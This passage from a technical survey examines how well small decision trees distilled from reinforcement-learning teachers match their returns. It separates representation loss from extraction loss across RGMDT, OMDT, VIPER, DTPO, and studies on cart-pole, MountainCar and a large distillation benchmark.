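*RGMDT* aims for a bound that depends on the size of the tree, which the DAgger theory lacks. It treats a tree as a way of grouping states, since all states that reach the same leaf get the same action. The loss in a leaf is the average value when each state gets its own best action, minus the average value when every state gets the best single action for the group.

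Suppose a leaf contains two equally frequent states, the first with action values (10, 8) and the second with (8, 10). A policy that could choose a different action in each state would get 10 in both. The leaf has to use the same action for both, so it averages (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and loses 1 point. If the values were (10, 8) and (5, 4), the first action would be best in both states and the leaf would lose nothing, even though the two states' values differ more.

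What matters here is the direction of the action values and not their size, so RGMDT measures similarity by cosine distance. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a state's list of action values and the average list for its leaf. The bound in the main theorem is

return gap ≤ O( √(ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1)) · n · Q_max ),

where ε is now the average cosine distance within leaves, L is the maximum number of leaves, n is the number of agents (each with its own tree), and Q_max is the length of the longest list of action values. Return here means average reward per step. The theorem assumes finite sets of observations and actions, access to the teacher's action values, and a balanced tree.

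The core of the proof is sound in outline. It splits each list of values into a part along the leaf's average and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part can make a state's best action differ from the average's best action, and its length is at most about √(2ε) · Q_max, where ε is that state's cosine distance. In the example with values (10, 8) and (8, 10), the perpendicular part has length 1.4, which is above the actual loss of 1.

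The bound's dependence on L is much less well supported. The proof establishes a bound of √ε · Q_max for one round of grouping, then divides it by a function of the number of rounds without showing why the gap should shrink that way. The formula also changes within the paper. For 32 leaves, the main theorem multiplies √ε · Q_max by about 0.5, but the end of the appendix proof multiplies it by about 0.17. The results section puts the logarithm in the numerator, so that version of the bound would grow with the number of leaves. It is safer to use the one-round bound, in which extra leaves help only by making each group more uniform and so reducing ε. Since ε depends on the finished tree, the bound cannot predict the loss for a given tree size before the tree is built.

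(The appendix also concedes that cosine distance may violate the triangle inequality, which a true metric must satisfy. The derivation of the bound doesn't use that inequality, so this affects the paper's title more than its result.)

### RGMDT's algorithm and experiments

RGMDT samples states from the teacher's stored experience and looks up their action values. A small neural network is trained to give the same cluster label to states with a small cosine distance, and to form clear clusters of similar size. At each tree node, a support vector machine finds the line or plane that best separates the labels, so the tests are oblique. With several agents, RGMDT adds one level to each agent's tree in turn and recalculates the action values given the trees built so far.

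The single-agent experiments used grid mazes of up to 10 by 10 cells. In the hardest maze, with two obstacles and a limit of 10 steps, a four-leaf RGMDT tree typically finished in about 5 steps, and most baselines often failed. In mazes with two agents, RGMDT succeeded with only two leaves per tree, while all the baselines, including MAVIPER, failed.

The full RGMDT method earned 41.95 in a multi-agent task. Replacing its oblique tests with CART reduced this to 26.16, and removing its clustering reduced it to 23.85. Part of RGMDT's lead over CART therefore comes from its richer tests, which a comparison at equal leaf count does not account for.

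The results on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, are less consistent:

| Training samples | Nodes | RGMDT | CART | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 40 | 567 | 443 | 346 |
| 80,000 | 64 | 777 | 449 | 453 |
| 800,000 | 40 | 467 | 458 | 456 |
| 800,000 | 64 | 459 | 461 | 490 |

RGMDT did much better than the others with the smaller dataset. With ten times as much data, its 64-node tree did worse than before and fell behind the random forest, which averages many trees and isn't readable. The standard deviations range from about 70 to 180, and the experiments had only three to five repetitions. The comparison omits VIPER and the teacher's return, so it doesn't show the return gap for Hopper.

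### Mazes with no representation loss

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a fairly shallow tree can lose no return on one class of tasks. Their mazes are grids in d dimensions with k box-shaped obstacles whose sides line up with the axes. Each move changes one coordinate by 1 and loses the agent one point, and a move into an obstacle leaves the agent where it is. For every such maze, some tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ) with oblique tests is an optimal policy, so the representation loss at that depth is zero.

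In two dimensions, the construction extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangular cells. No cell outside the obstacles contains any part of an obstacle, so the agent can move freely within its cell. The key lemma is that some shortest path passes through a corner of the current cell and then goes from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. Moves follow the axes, so a detour through a suitable corner adds no distance. This reduces an infinite maze to a finite set of corners, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can solve it.

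The tree first finds the agent's cell by binary search, which takes about log k tests per coordinate. It then compares up to four corners of the cell by the length of the route to the goal through each. The 2ᵈ in the theorem comes from this comparison, since a cell in d dimensions has up to 2ᵈ corners. The result still holds if every move has the same fixed probability of failing and leaving the agent in place. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise, and tasks other than mazes, as open problems.

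The title's claim of no tradeoff depends on measuring interpretability by depth. With 10 obstacles, the construction draws 21 lines in each direction and creates 484 cells. Following one decision takes roughly 13 tests, which a patient reader could manage. But each cell needs at least one leaf, so the tree has hundreds of leaves, far more than the 32 of a readable tree. Mansour and colleagues do not claim that their tree has the smallest possible depth, so smaller optimal trees may exist for particular mazes. The construction starts from a complete map of the obstacles and uses no teacher, so it doesn't show that VIPER or any other distillation method would find such a tree.

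## Distilled trees compared with the best tree of the same size

For tasks with up to a few thousand states, a solver can sometimes find the best tree of a given depth and prove that it is optimal. This makes it possible to measure representation loss and extraction loss separately. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer, one on provably optimal trees and one on training trees directly on reward.

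### Computing the best tree

Vos and Verwer's solver-based method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), uses no teacher. It requires a complete description of the task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite list of states and actions, every transition probability and reward, and the probability of starting in each state. OMDT turns this description into a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints and restricts some variables to 0 or 1.

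One half of the program describes the task. The variable x(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the expected reward for each state and action. The counts must also balance in every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a).

The left side is how often the agent acts in s. The right side is how often it starts there, p₀(s), plus how often it arrives from another state. With only these constraints, the solver would return an optimal policy with no limit on its complexity.

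The other half forces the policy to be a tree of fixed depth, using four kinds of 0/1 variable:

- which variable and threshold each node tests
- whether each state goes left (0) or right (1) at each node
- which action each leaf gives
- which action the policy takes in each state, written π(s, a).

Suppose a state reaches a certain leaf by going left at the root and right at the next node. Write d₁ and d₂ for the state's directions at those nodes, and let c be 1 if the leaf gives action a. The constraint is

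(1 − d₁) + d₂ + c − 2 ≤ π(s, a).

If the state reaches the leaf and the leaf gives a, the left side equals 1 and the policy must take a. In every other case the left side is 0 or less and the constraint has no effect. A last constraint, x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a)/(1 − γ), sets the count to zero for every action the tree does not take. With γ = 0.99, the count for the chosen action can be at most 100, the count for an agent that stays in one state forever and repeats one action.

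To prove that a tree is optimal, the solver first lets variables that must be 0 or 1 take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the return of any tree. It then fixes more and more of these variables at 0 or 1, and drops any combination whose limit is below the return of the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal once the difference between the upper limit and the tree's return is under 0.01%.

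The program grows with the number of states, actions and nodes, and solving time can grow exponentially with the program's size. For the 16-cell Frozen Lake at depth 3, the program has 328 variables and the solver took 2 seconds. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states, and its program has 61,239 variables. The solver took 50 minutes to prove a depth-1 tree optimal for this game and could not finish any deeper tree within the two-hour limit. It finished all 13 tasks at depth 1, ten at depth 2, and seven at depths 3 and 4.

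### Faster solvers

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPaynt, an exact method. It takes a group of candidate trees and computes the best policy in a larger set that contains them all. If that policy is no better than the best tree so far, dtPaynt discards the group. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a tree of the required depth can represent the policy. If none can, dtPaynt splits the group and repeats the process. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that dtPaynt is orders of magnitude faster than OMDT and can handle hundreds of thousands of states, provided that a good small tree exists.

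In one example, a slippery maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best depth-2 tree takes 13.3 steps. It avoids a staircase-shaped part of the maze and makes poor moves in the cells there. Limiting the depth to 2 adds half a step, or about 4%.

The method can also shrink an existing tree. On a model with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. A tree with 22 tests has 23 leaves, which is within the 32-leaf limit for readable size.

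*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed-up of about ten times over existing approaches, but its guarantee is weaker. SPOT alternates between computing the values of the current tree and solving for the best tree given those values. Each of these smaller problems has a provably optimal solution, but the final tree may not be the best one for the task. Its return is therefore a lower bound on the best return a tree of that size can achieve.

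*In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a search that needs no transition probabilities, only the ability to run the task. It guarantees the fewest steps to a goal, but the task must be deterministic and the thresholds must come from a fixed grid.

### Returns at depths 1 to 4

Vos and Verwer gave VIPER the best possible teacher, an optimal policy with exact action values. Each cell in the table gives the normalised return of the solver's tree, then that of VIPER's, averaged over three runs. An asterisk means the solver ran out of time, so a better tree may exist.

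| Task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 16 cells | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 64 cells | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Frozen Lake, 144 cells | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.68* / 0.19 | 0.81* / 0.19 |
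| Ordering stock for a shop | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Rebooting computers, network 1 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.92* / 0.88 | 0.91* / 0.92 |
| Rebooting computers, network 2 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.55* / 0.55 | 0.57* / 0.59 | 0.67* / 0.72 |
| Rebooting computers, tree-shaped network | −0.03 / −0.03 | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.71* / 0.57 | 0.86* / 0.86 |
| Tic-tac-toe | −0.06 / −0.06 | 0.61* / 0.61 | 0.43* / 0.80 | 0.68* / 0.83 |
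| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.36 / −0.64 | 0.19* / −0.31 | 0.50* / −0.10 | 0.64* / 0.23 |
| Traffic lights | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| XOR | 0.15 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

At depth 3, OMDT's trees reach at least 0.92 of the optimal return in eight of the 13 tasks. Vos and Verwer say that OMDT beats VIPER in 11 tasks at this depth, but three of those are ties. OMDT's tree is better in eight tasks and VIPER's in two, and in both of those OMDT's solver had run out of time. On tic-tac-toe, OMDT's depth-3 trees average 0.43, less than its depth-2 trees, even though any depth-2 tree also counts as a depth-3 tree.

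VIPER's trees also get worse as they get larger in some tasks. Between depth 2 and depth 3, VIPER's return falls from 0.90 to 0.83 on the 64-cell Frozen Lake and from 0.30 to 0.19 on the 144-cell version. Raising the depth limit can't make the best tree worse, so these drops must come from extraction.

### How much of the loss comes from size

In seven tasks, the solver proved its tree optimal at every depth (for traffic lights at depth 4, in only one of three runs). Averaging the table's figures over those seven tasks gives this split:

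| Depth | Representation loss | Extraction loss | Extraction loss without XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

The limit on tree size accounts for about nine tenths of the total loss at depth 1, but at depth 3 about nine tenths comes from the search failing to find the best tree of that size. By depth 4, both losses are small.

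XOR greatly raises the extraction loss at depths 2 and 3. Vos and Verwer included it because greedy tree-fitting is known to do badly on it. The state is a point in a square divided into four quarters, and diagonally opposite quarters need the same action. A first test down the middle leaves an even mix of actions on both sides, so CART scores it as useless, although it is the right first step. Three tests are enough for a perfect score, but VIPER's depth-2 tree scored only 0.13. Without XOR, the search still accounts for about four fifths of the loss at depth 3.

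These seven tasks probably make small trees look better than they are in general. A proof comes sooner when the tree's return is close to the unrestricted optimum, so the solver tends to finish on tasks where a small tree is enough. For the other six tasks, we have only bounds on extraction loss and representation loss. On the 144-cell Frozen Lake at depth 3, VIPER falls 0.81 short of the optimum. Based on the solver's tree, at least 0.49 of this is extraction loss, so at most 0.32 is representation loss. On the tiger task, extraction loss is at least 0.60 and representation loss is at most 0.50. On tic-tac-toe, the total shortfall is only 0.20, and we can't tell how it divides between the two losses because the solver's tree is weaker than VIPER's.

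### When an optimal teacher is a poor model

Extraction loss has two causes, and these figures combine them. CART may fail to find the tree that best fits its data, as happens on XOR, or the tree that best fits the teacher may not be the one with the highest return.

Vos and Verwer found the second cause by tracing 10,000 runs on the 144-cell Frozen Lake. The optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. An agent following this small tree could not reproduce the teacher's route and never reached that side. It stayed on the left, where the tree had too few leaves remaining to avoid the holes. The solver's tree used its leaves for cells that its agent visited.

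Kohler and colleagues' four-cell grid from the first section shows the same problem on its own, and is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in a random cell, and γ is 0.99. Every action at the bottom-right goal earns one point and leaves the agent there, while actions in the other cells earn nothing. Starting from the goal, the agent collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. Each step needed to reach the goal multiplies this total by 0.99.

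| Cell | Optimal actions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | right or down | 98.01 |
| Top right | down | 99 |
| Bottom left | right | 99 |
| Bottom right (goal) | any | 100 |

The average value is 99.0. The best tree with one test earns the same, so the representation loss at depth 1 is zero.

Imitation can miss that tree if the teacher breaks ties by taking the first action on its list and so goes left at the goal. The teacher then uses three different actions, and a tree with two leaves can hold only two. A student that goes right in the left column and left in the right column never reaches the goal from either upper cell, so its return is (100 + 99 + 0 + 0)/4 = 49.75. A tree with no tests that always goes right has the same return.

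Breaking ties at random largely fixed this problem for VIPER. Kohler and colleagues trained the teacher 100 times with each way of breaking ties, and it learned an optimal policy every time, so the problem could not be detected from the teacher's return.

With exact action values, VIPER's weights should have prevented the error even without random tie-breaking. All actions at the goal have the same value, so the goal's weight is zero and its "left" examples drop out of the training set. The teacher in the experiment had learned its values by trial and error, and inaccuracies in those values may have given the goal some weight.

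Ties of this kind also matter in larger tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found tasks where a depth-2 tree, with at most four leaves, can represent an optimal policy, but the optimal policy computed by Storm, a standard solver, does not fit in a depth-5 tree. Copying Storm's policy exactly in these tasks would require a tree too large to read.

### Learning which questions to ask

Training a tree on reward requires no teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task so that its solution is a tree. The agent sees only an upper and a lower bound for each state variable, rather than the true state, and can ask questions that tighten these bounds. Each question carries a small penalty, which discourages large trees.

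On the four-cell grid, x and y both run from 0 to 2, and the agent has only these bounds at the start of each decision. It tests whether x ≤ 1, finds that it is, and moves right. The bounds then reset for the next decision. The test is an internal node of a tree and the move is a leaf. Following the policy through every possible test result produces the complete tree, with no approximation. The policy can be a neural network during training, and the method does not require the transition probabilities.

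In the original experiments, trees trained this way matched VIPER's or did better. On cart-pole with a maximum depth of 2, three versions of the method averaged 198.7, 199.3 and 200 points, compared with 200 for VIPER. In a crafting task where some items are needed to make others, both methods were close to optimal, but the new trees averaged a depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER's.

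Topin and colleagues also designed a driving task in which the best deep tree cannot be pruned into the best shallow one. One of its three lanes is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes. When a depth limit made it impossible to avoid the potholes, the new method's tree used the safe lane. VIPER still imitated a teacher that weaved between lanes, and its trees had a lower return at every depth tested.

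### Why this kind of training often fails

Kohler and colleagues argue that hiding the true state makes the task partially observable. Before its first question, the agent has the same information in all four cells of the grid. The value of moving right then is an average over the cells the agent might be in, and this average changes with the policy. Improving one decision can therefore alter the estimated value of every other decision. The best policy that uses only the current bounds may also need to act at random, which an ordinary tree cannot do. Finding the best deterministic policy of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

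The experiments used the four-cell grid, with a wide range of training settings and a million steps per run. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error, found the optimal one-test tree in 3% of runs. It found an optimal policy in 50% of runs on the ordinary grid, and also in 50% of runs on the version with questions when it had access to the true state. Variants that used the true state during training but not afterwards found the best tree more often, though still not reliably. The most common result was a tree with a single leaf.

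A further test supports the explanation. The difficulty with partial observability disappears when the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, as in a classification problem, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree in such tasks. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) had already noted that these tasks can be rewritten as fully observable ones.

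In the grid experiment, Kohler and colleagues discount questions at the same rate as moves, so each question asked at the goal delays the next point. With no reward or penalty for questions, the one-test tree scores 48.8 on the modified task and the single leaf scores 49.75, even though the one-test tree earns twice as much on the real grid. Kohler and colleagues therefore had to reward questions instead of penalizing them, and they used a reward of 0.5 for the 3% result. The original method, by Topin and colleagues, largely avoids this distortion by giving questions a separate discount factor close to 1. The argument about partial observability applies either way, but the 3% figure comes from the version that discounts questions and moves equally.

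Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the cart-pole results, running each combination of settings 20 times. For the version based on DQN (deep Q-network, a neural form of Q-learning), the best combination averaged 53 points out of 200. For the version based on PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts action probabilities directly), it averaged 139. The original averages were 198.7 and 199.3. The best single trees scored 160 and 175, but the most frequent trees were trivial ones that scored about 10. A typical tree trained by imitation scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200.

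This attempt was not an exact replication, because Kohler and colleagues could not find out how the original study limited tree depth. They tried penalising extra questions and ending the episode. The 2021 paper describes a third method when discussing its driving task, which is to forbid further questions after the limit. Kohler and colleagues did not test that method because it does not fit the formal definition of an MDP. Their results still show that the approach is fragile, and they recommend working on imitation or on trees with a fixed structure instead.

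### Refitting the tree after every batch

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train trees on reward in a way that does not hide the state. Their algorithm, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), borrows its learning signal from PPO. During training, each leaf holds a probability for every action:

1. Start with a single leaf that makes all actions equally likely.
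2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps. A separate neural network estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.
3. For every recorded state, raise the target probability of actions that did better than expected and lower it for those that did worse.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets with a regression version of CART, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Every ten rounds, make a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and measure its return.
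6. After 1,500 rounds, return the best copy.

Since DTPO builds a new tree in each round, a poor first test need not be permanent. The new tree learns only from the latest batch, however, so a small batch can make it forget earlier behaviour. DTPO also still relies on CART's greedy search, and it can settle on a policy that no small change improves. (SYMPOL, a later method that also trains trees on reward, needed extra measures to stabilise training.)

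Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with three runs per task and at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average return in ten tasks and DTPO in seven. The difference exceeded two standard errors in only six tasks, of which DTPO did better in four and VIPER in two.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | VIPER's teacher (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 49.30 | 0.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
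| Rebooting computers, tree-shaped network | 4,843 | 5,412 | 4,840 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Frozen Lake, 144 cells | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 |

In the first three rows, VIPER's tree does as well as its teacher or slightly better, so distillation lost no return. The teacher had learned a poor policy, and DTPO did better because it does not use a teacher. Of DTPO's four successes, only tic-tac-toe shows a clear failure of distillation. VIPER's tree falls 0.31 short of its teacher there, and DTPO's tree of at most 16 leaves shows that at least 0.19 of that gap is extraction loss.

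In the 2024 study, VIPER shows no clear gap from its teacher on 12 of the 13 discrete tasks taken from the 2023 study, with tic-tac-toe the exception. This is more favourable to distillation than the 2023 result, partly because a learned teacher sets a lower standard than an optimal one. Results on the 144-cell Frozen Lake depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2023 study, VIPER's depth-4 trees earned 0.19 of the optimal return. In the 2024 study, its trees reached the goal in 62% of episodes, compared with 64% for the teacher. Both studies allowed up to 16 leaves, but the 2024 study set no depth limit, so a tree could grow deeper where it needed more tests. The teachers and the measures of return also differed, so it is unclear which change helped.

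## Distillation experiments on cart-pole and other classic control tasks

Cart-pole is one of the small physics simulations known as classic control. Others include MountainCar, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum, in which a motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there. Positions and speeds in cart-pole can take any value, so most exact solvers cannot handle it directly, and the measured gaps in return combine representation loss with extraction loss.

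### VIPER's one-test tree

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues reported that a VIPER tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the full 200 points on cart-pole. Its teacher, a network with a single hidden layer, also averaged 200 over 100 episodes. Unlike in the usual task, the policy had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright.

The one-test tree was hard to find without a teacher. Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q-iteration, which trains a tree from reward and refits it at every step. After 200,000 episodes, it reached only 104.3 points.

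A score of 200 means only that the pole stayed up for 200 steps. Stability is a stricter requirement, because the system must settle into the upright position from any start close to it. Bastani and colleagues tested for stability on a second version of the task, in which the cart did not have to move right. The distilled tree scored 200 again, but neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. A tree that can only push left or right with full force cannot be stable, because holding the pole still requires zero force.

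To get a stable tree, they changed both the teacher and the leaves. The new teacher was a classical control method that calculates forces from the equations of motion. The new tree was the one with two linear leaves mentioned earlier, which could apply a force of any strength up to a limit. It also scored 200.

The stability proof needs only the leaf that handles the upright state. A solver searched for an energy-like function that is zero at the upright state, positive at other nearby states, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system must settle upright. The solver found one in 3.9 seconds, and this proves stability from every state with all four variables within 0.03 of zero. The standard task starts episodes with each variable within 0.05 of zero, so this region covers about 13% of the possible starts (0.6⁴). The full stable region may be larger.

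Bastani and colleagues also proved that the tree that moves the cart to the right keeps the pole up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. All three trees had the same return but very different guarantees.

### What the 500-step version adds

Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 490 points is for CartPole-v1, a later version of the benchmark whose episodes last up to 500 steps. The longer episodes expose slow drift, because an episode in the standard simulator also ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre of the track. A cart that drifts 0.01 units per step from the centre has moved 2 units after 200 steps, so it earns the maximum return on the earlier 200-step version. On CartPole-v1, it reaches the limit at step 240 and earns less than half the maximum.

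The first VIPER tree moves the cart to the right by design, so its score of 200 is not evidence that a single decision test would be enough to balance the pole for 500 steps on a track of limited length.

### Varying the depth of the tree

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of tree size more systematically in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*. They trained networks on the 200-step cart-pole task and on MountainCar, then distilled each network into hard and soft trees of depth 2 to 9. Each node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the state variables and converts it into the probability of taking the right branch. They trained all the trees by plain copying.

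Besides return, the study measured two kinds of similarity to the teacher. Action agreement is fidelity measured on an evenly spaced grid of states. Value distance compares how well the two policies do from the same starting states:

value distance = √( average of (V_teacher(s) − V_student(s))² ) / max |V_student(s)|.

Here V(s) is the return actually collected in a run from state s.

On cart-pole, a hard tree of depth 2 with three tests averaged a return of 200. Every deeper hard tree did the same except the one of depth 3, whose shortfall must be extraction loss, since a smaller tree reached 200. Soft trees reached 200, within the margin of error, at depths 2 to 5 and at depth 7. The other deeper soft trees did slightly worse, which also suggests that size was not the limiting factor.

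The results for small cart-pole trees differ considerably between studies:

| Tests | Study | Method | Average return (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bastani and colleagues | VIPER, cart moving right | 200 |
| up to 3 | Topin and colleagues | VIPER | 200 |
| 3 | Dahlin and colleagues | plain copying | 200 |
| 3 | Li and colleagues | plain copying | 175.7 |
| 31 | Li and colleagues | plain copying | 190.0 |

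Li and colleagues' tree with 31 tests did worse than other groups' trees with three tests. The teacher and the training data evidently matter more on this task than tree size.

### MountainCar needs a larger tree, at least with plain copying

MountainCar has two state variables, position and velocity, and three actions (push left, push right or do nothing). The policy loses one point per step until the car reaches the hilltop, and the episode lasts at most 200 steps. Dahlin and colleagues' teacher averaged a return of −154. Hard trees matched it only at depth 7 or more.

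The study reports 330 parameters for the depth-7 tree, counting each test as two. That would mean 165 tests, but a tree of depth 7 can have at most 127. The figure makes sense if each leaf also counts as two, in which case the tree has 83 leaves, still well above the 32 leaves of a readable tree.

The best soft tree on MountainCar had depth 5 and 190 parameters. Its average return was below the teacher's, but the confidence intervals overlapped. It had only 32 leaves, but every test combined position and velocity, so it was harder to read than a hard tree with the same number of leaves. The teacher's decision boundaries are slanted and curved, so a hard tree needs many small rectangles to approximate them, while a soft tree can use slanted lines.

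This result may reflect the teacher more than the task. Dahlin and colleagues describe their teacher's policy as optimal, but Kohler and colleagues set the threshold for solving MountainCar at −110. (Their table appears to have swapped this value with the one for the continuous version of the task.) By that standard, a tree that matches a score of −154 has not solved MountainCar. Much of the larger tree's size may come from copying the details of a mediocre policy.

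### Why 80% agreement was enough

The first version of Dahlin and colleagues' paper reports that about 80% action agreement with the network gave comparable returns. This seems surprising over a sequence of up to 200 decisions, because a cart-pole student that chose wrongly 20% of the time would survive only five steps on average if every error were fatal.

This is because agreement on a grid gives equal weight to states that occur constantly and states that never occur. For MountainCar, the grid has 100 positions and 100 velocities, so 80% agreement leaves disagreements at 2,000 of the 10,000 grid points. Some of these can be impossible states, such as a car at the left wall that is still moving left (the simulator sets its velocity to zero). Many other disagreements probably reduce return only slightly. For example, a car that coasts for one step when it should have pushed loses a little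 speed and arrives slightly later.

The cart-pole grid is an even poorer match for the states a good policy visits. It covers the whole track and every pole angle up to 12 degrees, so it includes many states that a good policy avoids, because episodes start almost exactly at the centre and a good controller keeps the pole close to upright. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why agreement and return were not clearly related in their soft trees. The grid also leaves out many states that a good policy passes through at every step, because it limits both velocities to ±0.05, while one push in the standard simulator changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2.

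Value distance did not predict return well either. On MountainCar it hardly changed with depth, and for hard trees it rose slightly as their returns improved. This is probably in part because the formula squares the difference between teacher and student, so it penalizes a student equally for doing better or worse than its teacher. Some of the deeper hard trees slightly outperformed the teacher. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that agreement predicted return better than value distance on this task.

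A later version, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), leaves the 80% claim out of its list of contributions and adds a car-racing game in which the policy sees 96 × 96 greyscale pixels and chooses among 12 actions. It measures agreement on frames from the teacher's own laps. On a single track, hard trees matched the teacher's return at depth 16 and above, with almost perfect agreement. On three tracks, they needed depth 20 and more than 99% agreement to match it. Another type of student agreed on at most about 60% of frames and was practically useless.

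The two levels of agreement are not comparable, because one was measured on a grid of states and the other on states that the teacher visited. An agreement figure is of little use without the set of states on which it was measured. The car-racing result also comes from a favourable setting. The car always starts at the same point on a fixed track, so a tree that copies the recorded laps almost perfectly can repeat them.

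### A benchmark of 40,000 students

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers far more tasks and training runs than the earlier studies. It takes neural teachers from a public collection and distils them into 15 classes of student: one linear class, four sizes of small neural network, five sizes of axis-aligned tree and five sizes of oblique tree. The five tree sizes allow at most 8, 16, 32, 128 and 256 leaves, and three of them are readable by the convention used here.

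The imitation methods were behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger. Kohler and colleagues could use Q-DAgger only with teachers that estimate action values for a discrete set of actions. Most runs used 50,000 or 100,000 training examples in total.

The resulting scores differ sharply between the three families of tasks. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. The ranges are approximate and cover the different imitation methods:

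| Task family | Tasks | Students | Normalised return, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 8 | about 35,000 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | 4 | about 5,000 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Atari, from object positions | 4 | about 400 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Kohler and colleagues compared DAgger with behaviour cloning on two families of tasks, classic control and MuJoCo, and DAgger did better on both. On Atari, Q-DAgger did better than DAgger. This agrees with the theory, although the Atari comparison includes only about 1% of the students.

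Kohler and colleagues write that students almost always match their teachers on classic control. An average of 0.8 to 0.9 falls somewhat short of that, but the average includes very weak students, such as networks with two layers of two units, so a well-chosen tree can do much better. For MuJoCo and Atari, they write that the average student does not come close to the teacher.

These averages pool all 15 classes, so they don't give the loss for a tree of a given size. The study plots a separate curve for each size, but its written conclusions compare types of student. Neural networks tended to do best on classic control, and trees on Atari. The Atari result is interesting because the teachers are themselves networks, so network students might have been expected to do better.

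A second analysis keeps only the best student of each type for each task and runs it for another 100 episodes, so that a lucky score doesn't decide the result. Some fairly simple students solve HalfCheetah and Pong, even though the average scores for their types are low. An engineer can train many trees and keep the best one, so the average run overstates the loss the engineer has to accept. No student of any type solves Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables.

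Among the classic control tasks in Kohler and colleagues' comparison, trees looked weakest on LunarLander. Students could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, but a small neural network gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity, whether simplicity was measured by running time or by size in bytes. Neither measure counts leaves, so the result doesn't show how many leaves a tree would need.

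### A full score with a shaking cart

Distillation can also have drawbacks on a real machine that return doesn't measure. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a controller for InvertedPendulum, a form of cart-pole with a continuous force between −3 and 3. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and earns one point for each step in which the pole stays within about 12 degrees of upright.

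Random noise was added to the teacher's actions during recording so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. Like DAgger, this exposes the tree to states outside the teacher's normal path, but without running the student. The tree also received an extra variable, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A threshold on this variable works like an oblique split, although the test remains a simple comparison.

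The tree had a maximum depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves with one fixed force each. Al-Tamari and Kadour do not state how many leaves it had or report any smaller trees for comparison. Like the teacher, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, and the return gap was zero.

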